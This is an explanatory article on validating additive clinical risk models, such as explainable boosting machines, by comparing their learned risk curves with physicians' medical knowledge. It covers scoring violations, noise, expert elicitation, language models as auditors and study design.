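# Checking a medical risk model's learned curves against physicians' knowledge

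## Risk curves and the idea of checking them against medical knowledge

A clinical risk model uses a patient's hospital data to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as dying of pneumonia or returning to intensive care within three days of leaving it. Clinicians can use these estimates to help decide who needs a hospital bed and who can safely go home. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients, and it learns the patterns in those records, including some that no physician would want to act on.

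Many of these models combine their inputs in ways nobody can follow, but one family keeps a separate curve for each measurement and adds the curves up, so anyone can plot them. A physician can look at the curve for age or body temperature and compare it with what medicine teaches. Several research groups have proposed using that comparison to check a model before it is used on patients. How much the check can establish depends on what the curves represent.

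### A baseline plus a sum of curves

Statisticians call the family generalized additive models, or additive models for short. The formula is

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no event such as death is its probability. The x's are the patient's measurements. Each f is a risk curve, also called a shape function or risk function, which gives the amount that one measurement adds to or subtracts from the predicted risk. The baseline b₀ is the same for every patient, and the link function g sets the scale on which the terms are added. Logistic regression, long a standard tool in medicine, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

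For yes-or-no outcomes, the scale is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, and a sum of forty curves could easily leave that range. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so any total s can be converted back into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). However, equal steps in log-odds don't change the probability by equal amounts. In the conversion table in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), going from −3 to −2 raises the probability from 4.7% to 11.9%, going from 0 to +1 raises it from 50% to 73%, and going from +4 to +5 raises it by only about one percentage point.

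Their pneumonia model, for example, uses data on 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. Its baseline of −2.197 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. For a 40-year-old with a temperature above 41.5°C, the model adds at least one point for the fever and subtracts roughly 0.3 for being under 50. This example assumes that every other curve contributes nothing.

| Step | Total log-odds | Probability of death |
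|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 | 10.0% |
| Fever, +1.0 | −1.197 | 23.2% |
| Age, −0.3 | −1.497 | 18.3% |

The fever multiplies the odds by 2.7 and the patient's youth multiplies them by 0.74, whatever the patient's starting risk. The change in percentage points, however, does depend on the starting risk. Youth lowers this patient's risk by 4.9 percentage points, but it would have lowered the risk by only 2.4 points without the fever. A physician who thinks in percentages has to account for this when judging whether a curve is too steep.

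A convention also fixes how high each curve sits on its axis. Adding 0.5 to every point of the age curve and subtracting 0.5 from every point of the temperature curve changes no prediction. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) points out that the data therefore cannot determine the heights. Developers set them by centring, which means subtracting from each curve its average over the training patients and letting b₀ set the overall level. Zero on a risk curve then means average for this population, not healthy. Most of the pneumonia patients were between 60 and 90, so the age curve sits at −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A physician can sensibly compare only the curve's shape with medical knowledge, meaning where it rises or falls and how steeply. Centring also lets a developer delete a whole curve without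 changing the average score.

Sometimes the effect of one measurement depends on another. Developers can then add terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), called interaction surfaces, which software usually draws as heat maps. Caruana and colleagues included 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs in the pneumonia model. On the surface for age and cancer, risk is highest for the youngest patients with cancer and declines for those who get it later in life, while for patients without cancer it rises with age. Surfaces make inspection harder because the age curve alone shows only part of the effect of age in this model. The full effect is that curve plus every surface that involves age. Zhang and colleagues note that surfaces can also absorb effects that belong on the single curves.

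### How boosting builds a curve, and why it comes out jagged

Statisticians traditionally fitted additive models with splines, which are smooth curves pieced together from polynomials. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) uses decision trees instead. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced an open-source software package with the first EBM implementation, a fast version of the algorithm behind the pneumonia model.

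Training begins by sorting the values of each measurement into bins, at most a few hundred. The software then grows a very small decision tree on the first measurement, which makes one to three cuts in the range and assigns a number to each resulting interval. As *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes, the software multiplies those numbers by a low learning rate, and the results form the first version of that measurement's curve. It then grows a tree for the second measurement, then the third, fitting each to the error that remains. After the last measurement, the cycle starts again. For the best accuracy, Nori and colleagues recommended 5,000 such cycles at a learning rate of 0.01. Each tree uses only one measurement, so each curve remains a function of one measurement however many trees are added. The software also trains on many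 resampled versions of the data and averages the results, which steadies the curves. This is called bagging.

The procedure produces a table with one value per bin, which plots as a staircase. It does not require neighbouring bins to have similar values. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, also found problems with the bins themselves when they prepared curves for physicians to read. The algorithm aims for about the same number of patients in each bin. The bins were therefore too narrow to see on the screen where patients were plentiful, and wide where patients were scarce, which gave outlying values unintuitive risks.

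Some of the jaggedness in a learned curve is probably real. The pneumonia curve for age has small jumps at 67 and 86. When Caruana and colleagues fitted splines to the same data, the splines caught the broad trends but missed this sort of detail, and accuracy fell back towards that of logistic regression. They concluded that the extra detail "probably reflects genuine structure". *GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes splines as often too smooth for real-world data. But an overall gain in accuracy does not show that any particular bump is real. The jump at 67 has fairly tight error bars, and retirement and changes of insurance may explain it. The same curve also dips after age 100, where there are very few patients. Caruana and colleagues suspect mild overfitting there, meaning that the model has fitted chance patterns in its sample.

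Error bars matter because a plotted curve is a point estimate. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* that the curve will move if the model is retrained on a new dataset. Researchers usually measure how far it moves by retraining many times on resampled data, which takes a lot of computing. Fang and colleagues changed the boosting step to average trees instead of summing them, which let them derive confidence intervals for each curve with an amount of computation that does not grow with the number of patients. Without such an interval, a physician may object to a spike that reflects only chance variation among, say, forty patients.

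### What the plot is exact about

To make a prediction, an EBM looks up the patient's value in each table, adds the entries to the baseline and converts the total to a probability. Each plot is drawn from one of these tables, so it shows the values the model uses. Methods such as LIME and SHAP instead produce approximate explanations, after the fact, of predictions from a model too complex to read. Zschech and colleagues warn that these explanations can mislead.

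*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language-processing software, distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reaches its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Either property can occur without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because it measures only plausibility. They also hold that a label like "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other.

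An additive model's curves and surfaces can be checked for faithfulness with arithmetic. For each patient, one adds the values read from the curves and surfaces to the baseline, converts the sum to a risk, and compares the result with the model's output. If the two agree for every patient, the explanation is faithful. Faithfulness therefore doesn't depend on medical knowledge, and comparing the curves with physicians' beliefs cannot test it. If a cardiologist finds the blood pressure curve absurd, the curve still shows exactly what the model does with blood pressure. The disagreement means that either the model or the cardiologist's belief is wrong.

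The comparison tests whether the model itself is plausible, because the plotted curves are exactly the ones the model uses. That is arguably the more useful thing to know. With a separate explanation method, a physician's objection might concern the model or only the approximation, and there is no quick way to tell which. Even an exact plot of the model can be wrong about patients, because when two measurements rise and fall together, models with quite different curves can predict almost equally well. This is one of the reasons Zhang and colleagues urge restraint in calling additive models interpretable.

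### Three claims that one comparison might support

Three claims about a risk model need separate evidence: that physicians can read it, that it is right, and that physicians will accept it. Curves that look right to physicians are not enough to establish all three.

Physicians' ability to read a curve is the easiest to test, since questions about what a curve shows have correct answers. Hegselmann and colleagues asked physicians what risk a curve assigned to a given breathing rate, and whether the risk at 35 breaths a minute was lower than at 30. They asked separately whether the physician would include the curve in the model. Separating these questions is sound practice because approval is poor evidence of understanding. A physician may read a curve correctly and think it is nonsense, or misread it and approve of it.

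Whether the model is right depends on what happens to patients. A curve may describe the records correctly and still be a bad guide to a decision, as with the pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective. A physician's agreement is some evidence that a curve is right, to the extent that the physician's knowledge comes from somewhere other than the same data. In the pneumonia model's curve for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys clear, risk is low below 30 and high between 50 and 200. Physicians know independently that healthy values run from 10 to 20 and that values above 30 can point to kidney damage, heart failure or bleeding in the gut. This match is some reason to trust the curve, but it can't replace checking the model against what happens to new patients.

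Staff show whether they accept a model by what they do once it is on the ward. Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that they measured neither acceptance by medical staff nor clinical usefulness. Physicians might well accept a familiar-looking model that predicts badly, or ignore a good one because it interrupts their work.

Testing a model by expert impression is known as face validity. It is one of five kinds of validation listed in *Model Transparency and Validation* (Eddy, Hollingworth and Caro, 2012), which sets out recommendations for health care models on behalf of two professional societies. Experts evaluate a model's structure, data sources, assumptions and results. The other four kinds are checking that the code is accurate, comparing the model with other models of the same problem, comparing its results with real-world results, and comparing its predictions with events observed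 afterwards. Eddy and colleagues rank the last two as the strongest. Inspecting risk curves is an unusually detailed form of face validity because experts see the model's working parts as well as its output, but it still compares the model with opinion.

### Inspect once, then use

One reason to check the curves anyway is that, as Hegselmann and colleagues observe, staff in many clinical situations have no time to verify an explanation for each prediction. A model that explains each patient's prediction separately would require them to do this. With an additive model, experts could instead check the curves one by one before the model enters service, keeping the sound ones and removing or repairing the rest. Clinicians could then use the predictions without examining each one. Experts remove a curve by setting it to zero, which leaves the average score unchanged because the curves are centred.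 They repair a curve by redrawing it by hand, a step Caruana and colleagues describe for terms that experts know to be wrong.

Checking the curves against medical knowledge can reveal faults that accuracy scores miss. Developers normally measure accuracy on patients held back from training, but those patients come from the same records, so a misleading pattern in the records will improve the score in both groups. Hospitals also would not have to give up much accuracy to use a model that can be checked this way, at least on the datasets where researchers have made the comparison. The usual measure is ROC-AUC, which scores how well a model separates patients who have the outcome from those who do not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the pneumonia data, the additive model with surfaces scored 0.858, against 0.849 for the best of the less readable models that Caruana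 and colleagues trained beside it. On a much larger hospital readmission task, the scores were 0.7833 and 0.7835, respectively.

That second model had more than 4,000 terms, though, too many for anyone to inspect them all, so Caruana and colleagues looked only at the leading terms for three patients. The pneumonia model had 56 terms. Inspecting every term is realistic only for models closer to that size, and developers may have to discard inputs to get there. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues discarded inputs in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (2022), when they put the proposal into practice at a hospital in Münster. A small team there inspected 85 curves and surfaces in four hours.

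The curves have to be checked once for each trained model, because retraining on new data produces new curves and approval of the old ones does not carry over. The 2020 paper suggests a regular cycle, perhaps monthly, in which developers retrain the model and a team from several disciplines inspects it again.

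## Putting physicians' expectations into testable form

Before a team can reject a curve because it looks wrong, it has to decide what would count as a failure. A testable expectation names the measurement, the range of values, the shape, and the smallest departure that matters. For example, anyone with the table of values behind the curve can check the expectation that "between 1 and 10 mg/dL of creatinine, predicted risk should never fall by more than 0.25 log-odds."

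### Forms of expectation

The simplest expectation is that predicted risk should move in one direction, up or down, as a given factor increases. Scores in clinical use have violated even this expectation. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) reports that under the Transplant Benefit Score, which the UK introduced in 2018 to match patients with donated livers, a patient's predicted survival can rise when they get cancer.

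Expecting a curve to be monotone is stricter than expecting an overall direction, because a monotone curve never reverses. *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023) plots curves from a pneumonia model in which the predicted risk of death falls once creatinine passes about 5, and again past 10.4. Creatinine builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so a physician might expect risk to rise monotonically with it, and both falls would contradict that expectation.

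Sodium is dangerous at both extremes, so the expected risk curve is a U with its bottom in the normal range. A developer can test this as two monotone expectations: risk should fall as sodium rises to the normal range, then increase beyond it. The sodium curve in the same pneumonia model fails on both sides, because risk drops sharply from 159 upwards and is lower than expected below 110. A straight line would also fail this test. Expecting a straight line where the true curve is a U causes false alarms, so Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, treated a bend in the blood pressure curve as established knowledge. In their data on stroke patients, both low and high systolic pressure go with worse outcomes.

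A threshold expectation specifies the value at which risk should change. If physicians expect the risk of diabetes to climb once glucose passes 126 mg/dL, a curve that stays flat until 160 mg/dL fails the test. Physicians can also expect no threshold, as with age 69, where nothing in medicine explains why the risk after a stroke should jump. Liu and Yang's rule confirms such a jump only if the model's average prediction changes by at least 0.25 log-odds between two points, one below the threshold and one above it, each 2% of the measurement's usual range away. An increase of 0.25 log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.3.

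Expectations about the size of an effect are harder to obtain because few physicians think in log-odds. They can more easily rank two effects. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) states that, for patients who have had lung cancer surgery, coughing up blood and difficulty breathing should each raise the probability of death more than coughing does. A model that adds 0.5 to the log-odds for a cough and 0.2 for coughing up blood would fail this test, even though it correctly treats both symptoms as raising the risk.

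### Scoring a violation

Some departures matter more than others, and a score helps to rank them. For a curve that should rise, one can take each interval and measure how far the curve lies below the highest value it reached in any earlier interval. Call this shortfall d, and set it to zero where the curve is at a new high. If w is the share of patients in the interval, the violation score is

V = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

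Each interval is compared with the highest earlier value, not just with its neighbour, so a curve that drops and stays down keeps adding to its score. A curve that should fall is scored the same way after its signs are reversed, and one that should be U-shaped is scored separately on each side.

Here is an invented creatinine curve with five intervals:

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Share of patients | Curve (log-odds) | Earlier maximum | Shortfall | Share × shortfall |
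|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | 30% | −0.40 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 25% | +0.10 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 25% | 0.00 | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 2.0 to 5.0 | 15% | +0.70 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 5.0 | 5% | −0.20 | +0.70 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The score, which is the average shortfall per patient in log-odds, is 0.070. Nearly two thirds of it comes from the 5% of patients with the highest creatinine. The model puts their odds of dying 59% below those of patients in the next-lower interval. If only 1% of patients were in the top interval, the same fall would add just 0.009 to the score, even though those patients might be the sickest in the hospital. The largest single fall is therefore worth reporting next to the score.

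Published measures count violations differently. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, studied a model that predicts whether bladder cancer will return. For each patient, they changed one measurement to the next-worse value, kept everything else fixed, and counted how often the predicted risk fell. On the invented curve, the predicted risk would fall for patients in the second and fourth intervals, who make up 42% of those with a worse interval to move to. This count doesn't show how far the risk falls, so Abbas and colleagues also report the largest fall.

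*Talking Trees* (2025) uses an index, (B − A)/(B + A), in which B counts the cases that follow the expected direction throughout and A counts those that depart from it anywhere. The index works poorly for an additive model without interaction surfaces, because every patient has the same curve and a single dip of any depth gives the worst possible value, −1.

### Separating a violation from noise

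Suppose the invented curve came from 2,000 patients and a model with a baseline risk of 10%. The standard error of the log-odds in an interval is roughly 1/√(np(1−p)), where n is the number of patients in the interval and p is their risk. This formula treats the intervals as separate groups and ignores the other measurements, but it gives the right order of magnitude. The fall of 0.10 between the second and third intervals then has a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.51, so the true curve could easily be rising there. The fall of 0.90 at the top has a confidence interval from 0.13 to 1.67, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With half as many patients, that confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 2.0, which includes the possibility of a flat or rising curve.

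Comparing the error bars on a plot by eye would have given the wrong answer. The bar for the fourth interval runs from 0.41 to 0.99 and the bar for the fifth from −0.91 to 0.51, so they overlap, yet the confidence interval for the fall excludes zero. The fall itself therefore needs a confidence interval. For an EBM, a developer can retrain on many resampled versions of the data and measure the fall each time, although Fang and colleagues call error estimates from resampling "only heuristically justified".

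Noise also inflates the violation score, because a chance fall adds to it and a chance rise cannot bring it below zero, so a model will usually score a little above zero even when patients' true risk rises steadily. A team that inspects dozens of curves with dozens of intervals each will also find some falls that exclude zero by chance. Abbas and colleagues repeated their test on 50 overlapping splits of the data to see which violations recurred. This shows whether a violation is stable, but the splits share most of their patients, so independent confirmation requires new patients.

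A sensible rule is to count a fall as a contradiction only if its confidence interval excludes zero and it is large enough to matter clinically. If the smallest fall that matters is set at 0.25, the invented curve has one contradiction, above 5 mg/dL.

### Three questions that sound alike

Consider hospital patients who walk with a stick. They die more often than other patients, largely because they are older and frailer. Compared with patients of the same age and frailty, they may be at no greater risk. Taking their sticks away would probably do harm, because some of them would fall. A physician who hears the question "do sticks go with higher risk?" could correctly answer yes or no, depending on which comparison comes to mind. Careful wording separates the three:

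- **Risk in the whole subgroup:** of 100 patients who use a stick, how many will die?
- **Risk with other measurements held fixed:** two patients match on everything else in this list, and only one uses a stick. Which is more likely to die?
- **Effect of changing the measurement:** if this patient stopped using a stick, how would the risk change?

A risk curve shows only how risk differs between patients who match on the model's other inputs, so physicians need to see the list of inputs before they say what shape they expect. If the model has no measure of frailty, the curve for sticks will absorb some of frailty's effect, and physicians should expect it to rise instead of staying flat.

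The bladder cancer data show that a question about the disease can have a different answer from a question about the recorded patients. Cancer returned in 45.1% of patients with the least advanced stage, 28.4% of those at the next stage and 18.8% of those with carcinoma in situ, an aggressive flat tumour. Recurrence therefore fell across these groups, although physicians are taught that risk rises with stage. With the other inputs held fixed, a logistic regression still gave worse stages a lower risk in 41 of the 50 splits, and a model built from decision trees lowered its prediction in 74.3% of the moves to a worse stage. These results don't mean that a more advanced tumour protects patients. Abbas and colleagues think that sicker patients probably received more aggressive treatment, but they make no causal claim. A urologist asked whether risk rises with stage will most likely think about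 the disease itself and say yes, which is right about tumours but contradicts a curve that describes these patients correctly.

Subgroup rates can also match what physicians are taught when the model does not. Patients with more tumours did have more recurrences, yet the tree-based model lowered its prediction in 19.7% of the moves to a higher number of tumours. Anyone who asks physicians about subgroup rates and tests their answers against the model's curve, or the reverse, will therefore attribute errors to the wrong source. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), for example, asked clinicians to estimate the risk of whole subpopulations. Those estimates can fairly be compared with death rates, but not with a curve.

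### Where expectations can come from

Only a survey can ask physicians the exact question, with the model's own inputs listed. Moler-Zapata, Hutchings and colleagues (2024), in *An Approach for Combining Clinical Judgment with Machine Learning*, surveyed six clinicians with at least 25 years' experience each before fitting a model of whether patients with appendicitis do better with emergency surgery. The team circulated a draft questionnaire for comment and revised it. The clinicians then independently rated 28 long-term conditions as low, medium or high priority, based on how much each condition influences the choice of treatment "and/or" changes how well the treatment works, so a "high" could mean either. A survey about risk curves would have to ask about one thing at a time. It might also have to include training in probability, which *AutoElicit* (2024) notes is the first step in standard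 procedures for getting numbers from experts. Surveys can also supply directions that a model must follow, as in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), which used them for prostate cancer.

Textbooks and reference ranges take less time to consult. A reference range gives the values usual in healthy people, so it can show where the bottom of a U-shaped risk curve should be. It doesn't show how steeply risk should climb outside the range, or what happens among patients who are already ill. Published risk systems come closer to what a curve shows, and Abbas and colleagues took the expected directions for seven measurements from two European systems for bladder cancer. But expectations taken from older systems may not apply to today's patients. The tables that most clinicians use for this cancer date from before the current maintenance treatment, and their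 concordance in recent practice can fall to 0.554, where 0.5 is chance.

Clinical protocols have the advantage of precise cut-offs. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024) used two rules for diabetes in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*. One rule predicts diabetes if a patient's body mass index is at least 30 and glucose is at least 126, and the other predicts health if the index is at most 25 and glucose is at most 100. They applied the rules to 768 women and compared two neural networks, one trained on the data alone and one trained with extra weight on patients whom the rules classify correctly.

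Their first measure, relative accuracy, is the share of patients classified correctly by the protocol whom the model also classifies correctly. It rose from 0.903 for the ordinary network to 0.965 for the one with the extra weighting, while overall accuracy rose only from 0.762 to 0.765. The gain in relative accuracy is unsurprising because the training rewarded this kind of agreement, but it would not have been visible from overall accuracy alone. Relative accuracy excludes patients whom the protocol misclassifies or does not cover, such as a woman with an index of 27.

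The other measure, explanation similarity, compares reasons. Sirocchi and colleagues approximated each network with a small set of if-then rules and cut every measurement into intervals at the thresholds in those rules and the protocol's. For each patient they wrote down the rule that applied as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every interval the rule allows. They then compared this row with the protocol's row and averaged the result over patients. If the protocol's row is 0011 and the model's is 0111, the four formulas they tried give:

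| Formula | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| XNOR | matching entries, out of all entries | 0.75 |
| Jaccard | shared ones, out of positions where either row has a one | 0.67 |
| Cosine | shared ones, divided by the square root of the product of the two counts of ones | 0.82 |
| Dice | twice the shared ones, divided by the total number of ones | 0.80 |

The network trained with the rules scored closer to the protocol on all four measures, most consistently on XNOR, which also gives credit when both rows exclude an interval. Each interval counts equally, however few patients it contains. Sirocchi and colleagues plan to weight intervals by length or number of patients, much as the violation score does.

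An additive model's curves can be inspected directly, so approximate rules aren't needed to describe it. But each diabetes rule combines two measurements, so a fair comparison uses the sum of the curves for those measurements, plus their interaction surface if the model has one.

### Language models as critics

Large language models have been trained on more medical text than any physician has read, and several groups have asked them both to supply the expectation and to judge the curve. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 each curve as a list of intervals and values. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and recognised 11 of 12 monotone curves, but it called 9 of 50 other curves monotone, though most of those 9 were nearly monotone. When they swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic,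 GPT-4 described the altered curve accurately and called it counterintuitive.

The expectations were less dependable. Lengerich and colleagues had GPT-4 list the surprises in the pneumonia model, and it included the fall in risk as blood pressure rises, on the grounds that high pressure is a health hazard. But very low pressure is a well-known danger sign in hospital patients, so a falling curve is expected over much of the range. Another listed surprise, that risk rises with albumin "up to about 2.1", could refer to any of three features of the curve. The older GPT-3.5 listed and explained five surprises without being shown a model.

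Today's models are far stronger, and Liu and Yang tested one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, under stricter conditions. They trained eight risk models, two of them EBMs, on data from a large stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. The flaw was a reversed risk factor, an implausible step of one log-odds unit, or a subgroup whose predicted risk was one unit too low. GPT-6 Astra could not see any curves and could only submit made-up patients and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and almost always listed it first. All three misses were on the smallest reversal, of an effect of 0.29.

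False alarms were the main weakness. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those described something real but small, typically a step of about 0.15. Liu and Yang could not find another 164 in the model, and these may hold only for the made-up patients that GPT-6 Astra tried, or not at all. The EBMs drew 22.5 reports per run, compared with 1.5 for logistic regression, because their curves are made of steps and nearly every step can look like a problem. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 relationships in the unaltered models that it labeled unexpected. Only 11% of them held in later patients, compared with 6% of random pairs of measurements, so most were noise rather than new medical findings.

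Liu and Yang also wrote a simple script and gave it a list of ten risk factors whose direction is well established. It found all 24 flaws. They knew which kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it, which made the comparison with GPT-6 Astra uneven, but their instructions to GPT-6 Astra named the same three kinds. A program that checks curves against a written list of expectations can evidently catch large errors without a language model. A language model may be most useful for drafting that list, which physicians can correct before anyone runs the program.

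### Recording expectations first, and handling disagreement

Once people have seen a curve, they can usually think of a reason for it. GPT-4 did this often in its comments on the pneumonia curves. For example, it suggested that risk falls at high creatinine because those patients receive more specialised care, and that risk is low at very low sodium because doctors treat that condition aggressively. Either explanation could be true, but a physician with the same medical knowledge could explain a rise just as easily, and if an expectation fits both a rise and a fall, no test against the curve could contradict it.

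Writing the expectation down before seeing the curve prevents it from being adjusted to fit. The record should include the wording of the question, the list of inputs, the range of values, the expected shape, the smallest departure that counts and how confident the physician is. A physician who changes position after seeing the curve may be right to do so, and the team should then keep both versions. Liu and Yang, for example, fixed their judging rules before any run and predicted that at most 10% of reported problems would fail the check. When 60% failed, they published that figure and stated that their more lenient reclassification was made after the fact. If they had chosen the rules afterwards, readers could not have known how far the result was from what they expected.

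Physicians will also disagree with one another. In the appendicitis survey, the intraclass correlation was 0.62, where 1 means perfect agreement. Moler-Zapata and colleagues averaged the six ratings and kept the nine conditions that averaged at least "medium". Averaging works for ranking priorities, but it can mislead when physicians are predicting the shape of a curve. If three physicians expect a rise and three expect a fall, the average is a flat line that none of them expects.

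It is better to collect the physicians' answers independently and see where they disagree before showing anyone the curve. Sometimes one physician has answered about whole subgroups and another about matched patients, and clearer wording resolves the disagreement. Sometimes they agree on part of the range. If one expects risk to rise once systolic pressure drops below 100 and another once it drops below 90, both expect a rise below 90, and the team can test that. Where they still disagree, the team has no shared expectation to test and should record that part of the curve as untested, not as passed.

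## Choosing curves that match or contradict medical knowledge

A study of whether physicians can spot faulty curves needs to include both curves that agree with medical knowledge and curves that contradict it. With only one kind, a physician could get a perfect score by approving everything or rejecting everything without looking. The 2020 study by Hegselmann and colleagues, in which twelve physicians read and judged parts of a risk model, therefore included both.

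### How the 2020 study chose its eight plots

The model predicts whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours. Hegselmann and colleagues trained it on 14,681 stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital. Its inputs are the mean and standard deviation of 17 variables, such as heart rate and blood pH, over the 48 hours. The standard deviation measures how much a patient's values fluctuated. Each of the 34 inputs has its own risk curve. An additive model with all 714 inputs of the original benchmark scored better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.872 instead of 0.850, but a reviewer would have had to inspect 714 curves as well as the surfaces.

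The 34 inputs form 561 pairs. The model includes 34 interaction surfaces: the 17 most important that combine two means, and the 17 most important that combine a mean with a standard deviation. Importance here is the variance of a curve's or surface's contribution across patients.

A machine learning researcher, a medical specialist with a scientific background and a doctor with expertise in teaching medicine then discussed all 68 plots. They wanted four types, with one plot of each type that followed medical knowledge and one that went against it. Where several plots qualified, they favoured the more important. Judging by the order in which the paper lists the eight, the pairs were:

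| Type | Follows medical knowledge | Against medical knowledge | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Respiratory rate | pH | 4 + 4 |
| Standard deviation | Oxygen saturation | Heart rate | 5 + 4 |
| Mean by mean | Motor response and systolic blood pressure | Heart rate and temperature | 3 + 3 |
| Mean by standard deviation | Motor response and fluctuation in oxygen saturation | Inhaled oxygen and fluctuation in pH | 4 + 3 |

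The last column counts the yes-or-no statements that the same three people wrote about each plot, such as whether the lowest pH carries the highest risk. Twelve physicians each responded to 30 statements, for a total of 360 answers.

The team excluded every plot that used the standard deviation of motor response grades. Motor response is one part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades how conscious a patient is. A standard deviation of such grades has no mathematical definition and would confuse readers. Two of the chosen surfaces still use the mean of the motor grades, which is open to a similar objection. The model also had one curve for the scale's total score and separate curves for its components, so a physician could not properly judge any of these curves without the others.

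The remaining plots were hard to sort. Many surfaces had such a weak signal that the team could not find the highest and lowest risks by eye, and some curves had spikes that may have made them harder to read. The team eventually counted a plot as contradictory only if it clearly departed from medical knowledge in "relevant regions" (the paper's term). This rule sensibly ignores small wiggles and stray values at the edges. But it sets no minimum size for a contradiction and doesn't define a relevant region, so another team could use it and choose differently from the same 68 plots.

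Two years later, Hegselmann and colleagues used a somewhat firmer rule in the readmission study in Münster. The inspecting team agreed on a list of possible problems before looking at any curve, and it removed a curve only if it clearly showed a problem in a range that covered many patients. The team labelled 13 of 85 plots as contradicting medical knowledge and removed 6 of them for that reason. One of these was for hematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells. Risk should increase as hematocrit falls, but the model raised it between about 25% and 28.5% and lowered it on both sides of that range. Even with the firmer rule, the team found these judgments hard to make, and Hegselmann and colleagues expected that other judges would often disagree.

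### What eight plots cannot separate

The design has one plot in each cell, so any difference between the respiratory rate curve and the pH curve could come from the contradiction or from anything else that distinguishes the two. Comparing all four pairs helps only a little. If contradiction made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss, and four tosses all land the same way one time in eight. Researchers usually require a probability of one in twenty or less, so the result would have been inconclusive even if physicians had done worse on the contradicting plot in every pair. At least six pairs are needed, because six tosses all land the same way only one time in 32.

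The 360 answers make the study look larger than it is. The physicians answered 83% of the statements correctly, and the paper puts the margin at 2 percentage points, which is the standard error for 360 independent answers. Answers about the same plot are unlikely to be independent, because a confusing plot will trip up several people. If n answers come in groups of m, and two answers in the same group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

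n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Here m averages 45. With a correlation of 0.2, which is only an assumption, 360 answers are worth about 37, and the standard error rises to 6 points. The formula still leaves out the fact that each physician gave 30 of the answers.

Curves that contradict medical knowledge may also be more complex. A jagged curve has more places where it can depart from what physicians expect, so the contradicting plots might be harder to read. But they could also be simpler. In the readmission study, the team found it harder to justify removing a curve they could not interpret and tended to trust the model instead. A team like that would label contradictions mostly on simple curves, where they are easiest to see. The 2020 design matched plots by type, which is a rough guide to complexity, but not by number of bends or importance. All the physicians also saw the two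 curves for means first, so practice could explain part of any difference between types.

The people who labelled the plots also decided which features mattered and wrote the statements about them. They may have unintentionally written clearer statements for plots that made sense to them. The physicians knew nothing about the evaluation beforehand, but they came from the same hospital department as four of the paper's six authors, so they probably shared some local habits of thought. The physicians also had less information than the team's rule required. The software could draw histograms of how many patients had each value, but Hegselmann and colleagues left these out for simplicity, so a physician who saw an odd stretch of curve could not tell whether it covered thousands of patients or only a few.

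The hardest problem is that nobody knows whether a naturally occurring contradiction is an error. The pH curve may have correctly shown how risk varied among these patients with the other inputs held fixed. If so, a physician who rejected it might have been relying on textbook knowledge that did not apply. Because the decision to keep or remove a plot has no known correct answer, the study could measure only whether physicians agreed with one another on it.

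### Planting an error

Researchers can get around this by damaging a sound curve themselves. The simplest way is to turn it upside down:

f\*(x) = −f(x)

Flipping a centred curve keeps its average at zero and preserves its number of bends, steepness and importance, so the original is a perfectly matched control. However, a flip is a large error that a physician can catch by glancing at the curve's overall direction.

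A subtler change is a dip. Researchers lower the curve by h between two values a and b, then raise the whole curve by h times the share of patients in that range to return its average to zero. For example, if they lower a creatinine curve by 0.5 log-odds over a range with 8% of patients, they then raise the whole curve by 0.04. Patients in the dip end up 0.46 lower than before, which reduces their predicted odds of dying by 37%. A dip adds two sharp edges, so the control should have edges too. One option is to add a step of the same size in the direction physicians expect.

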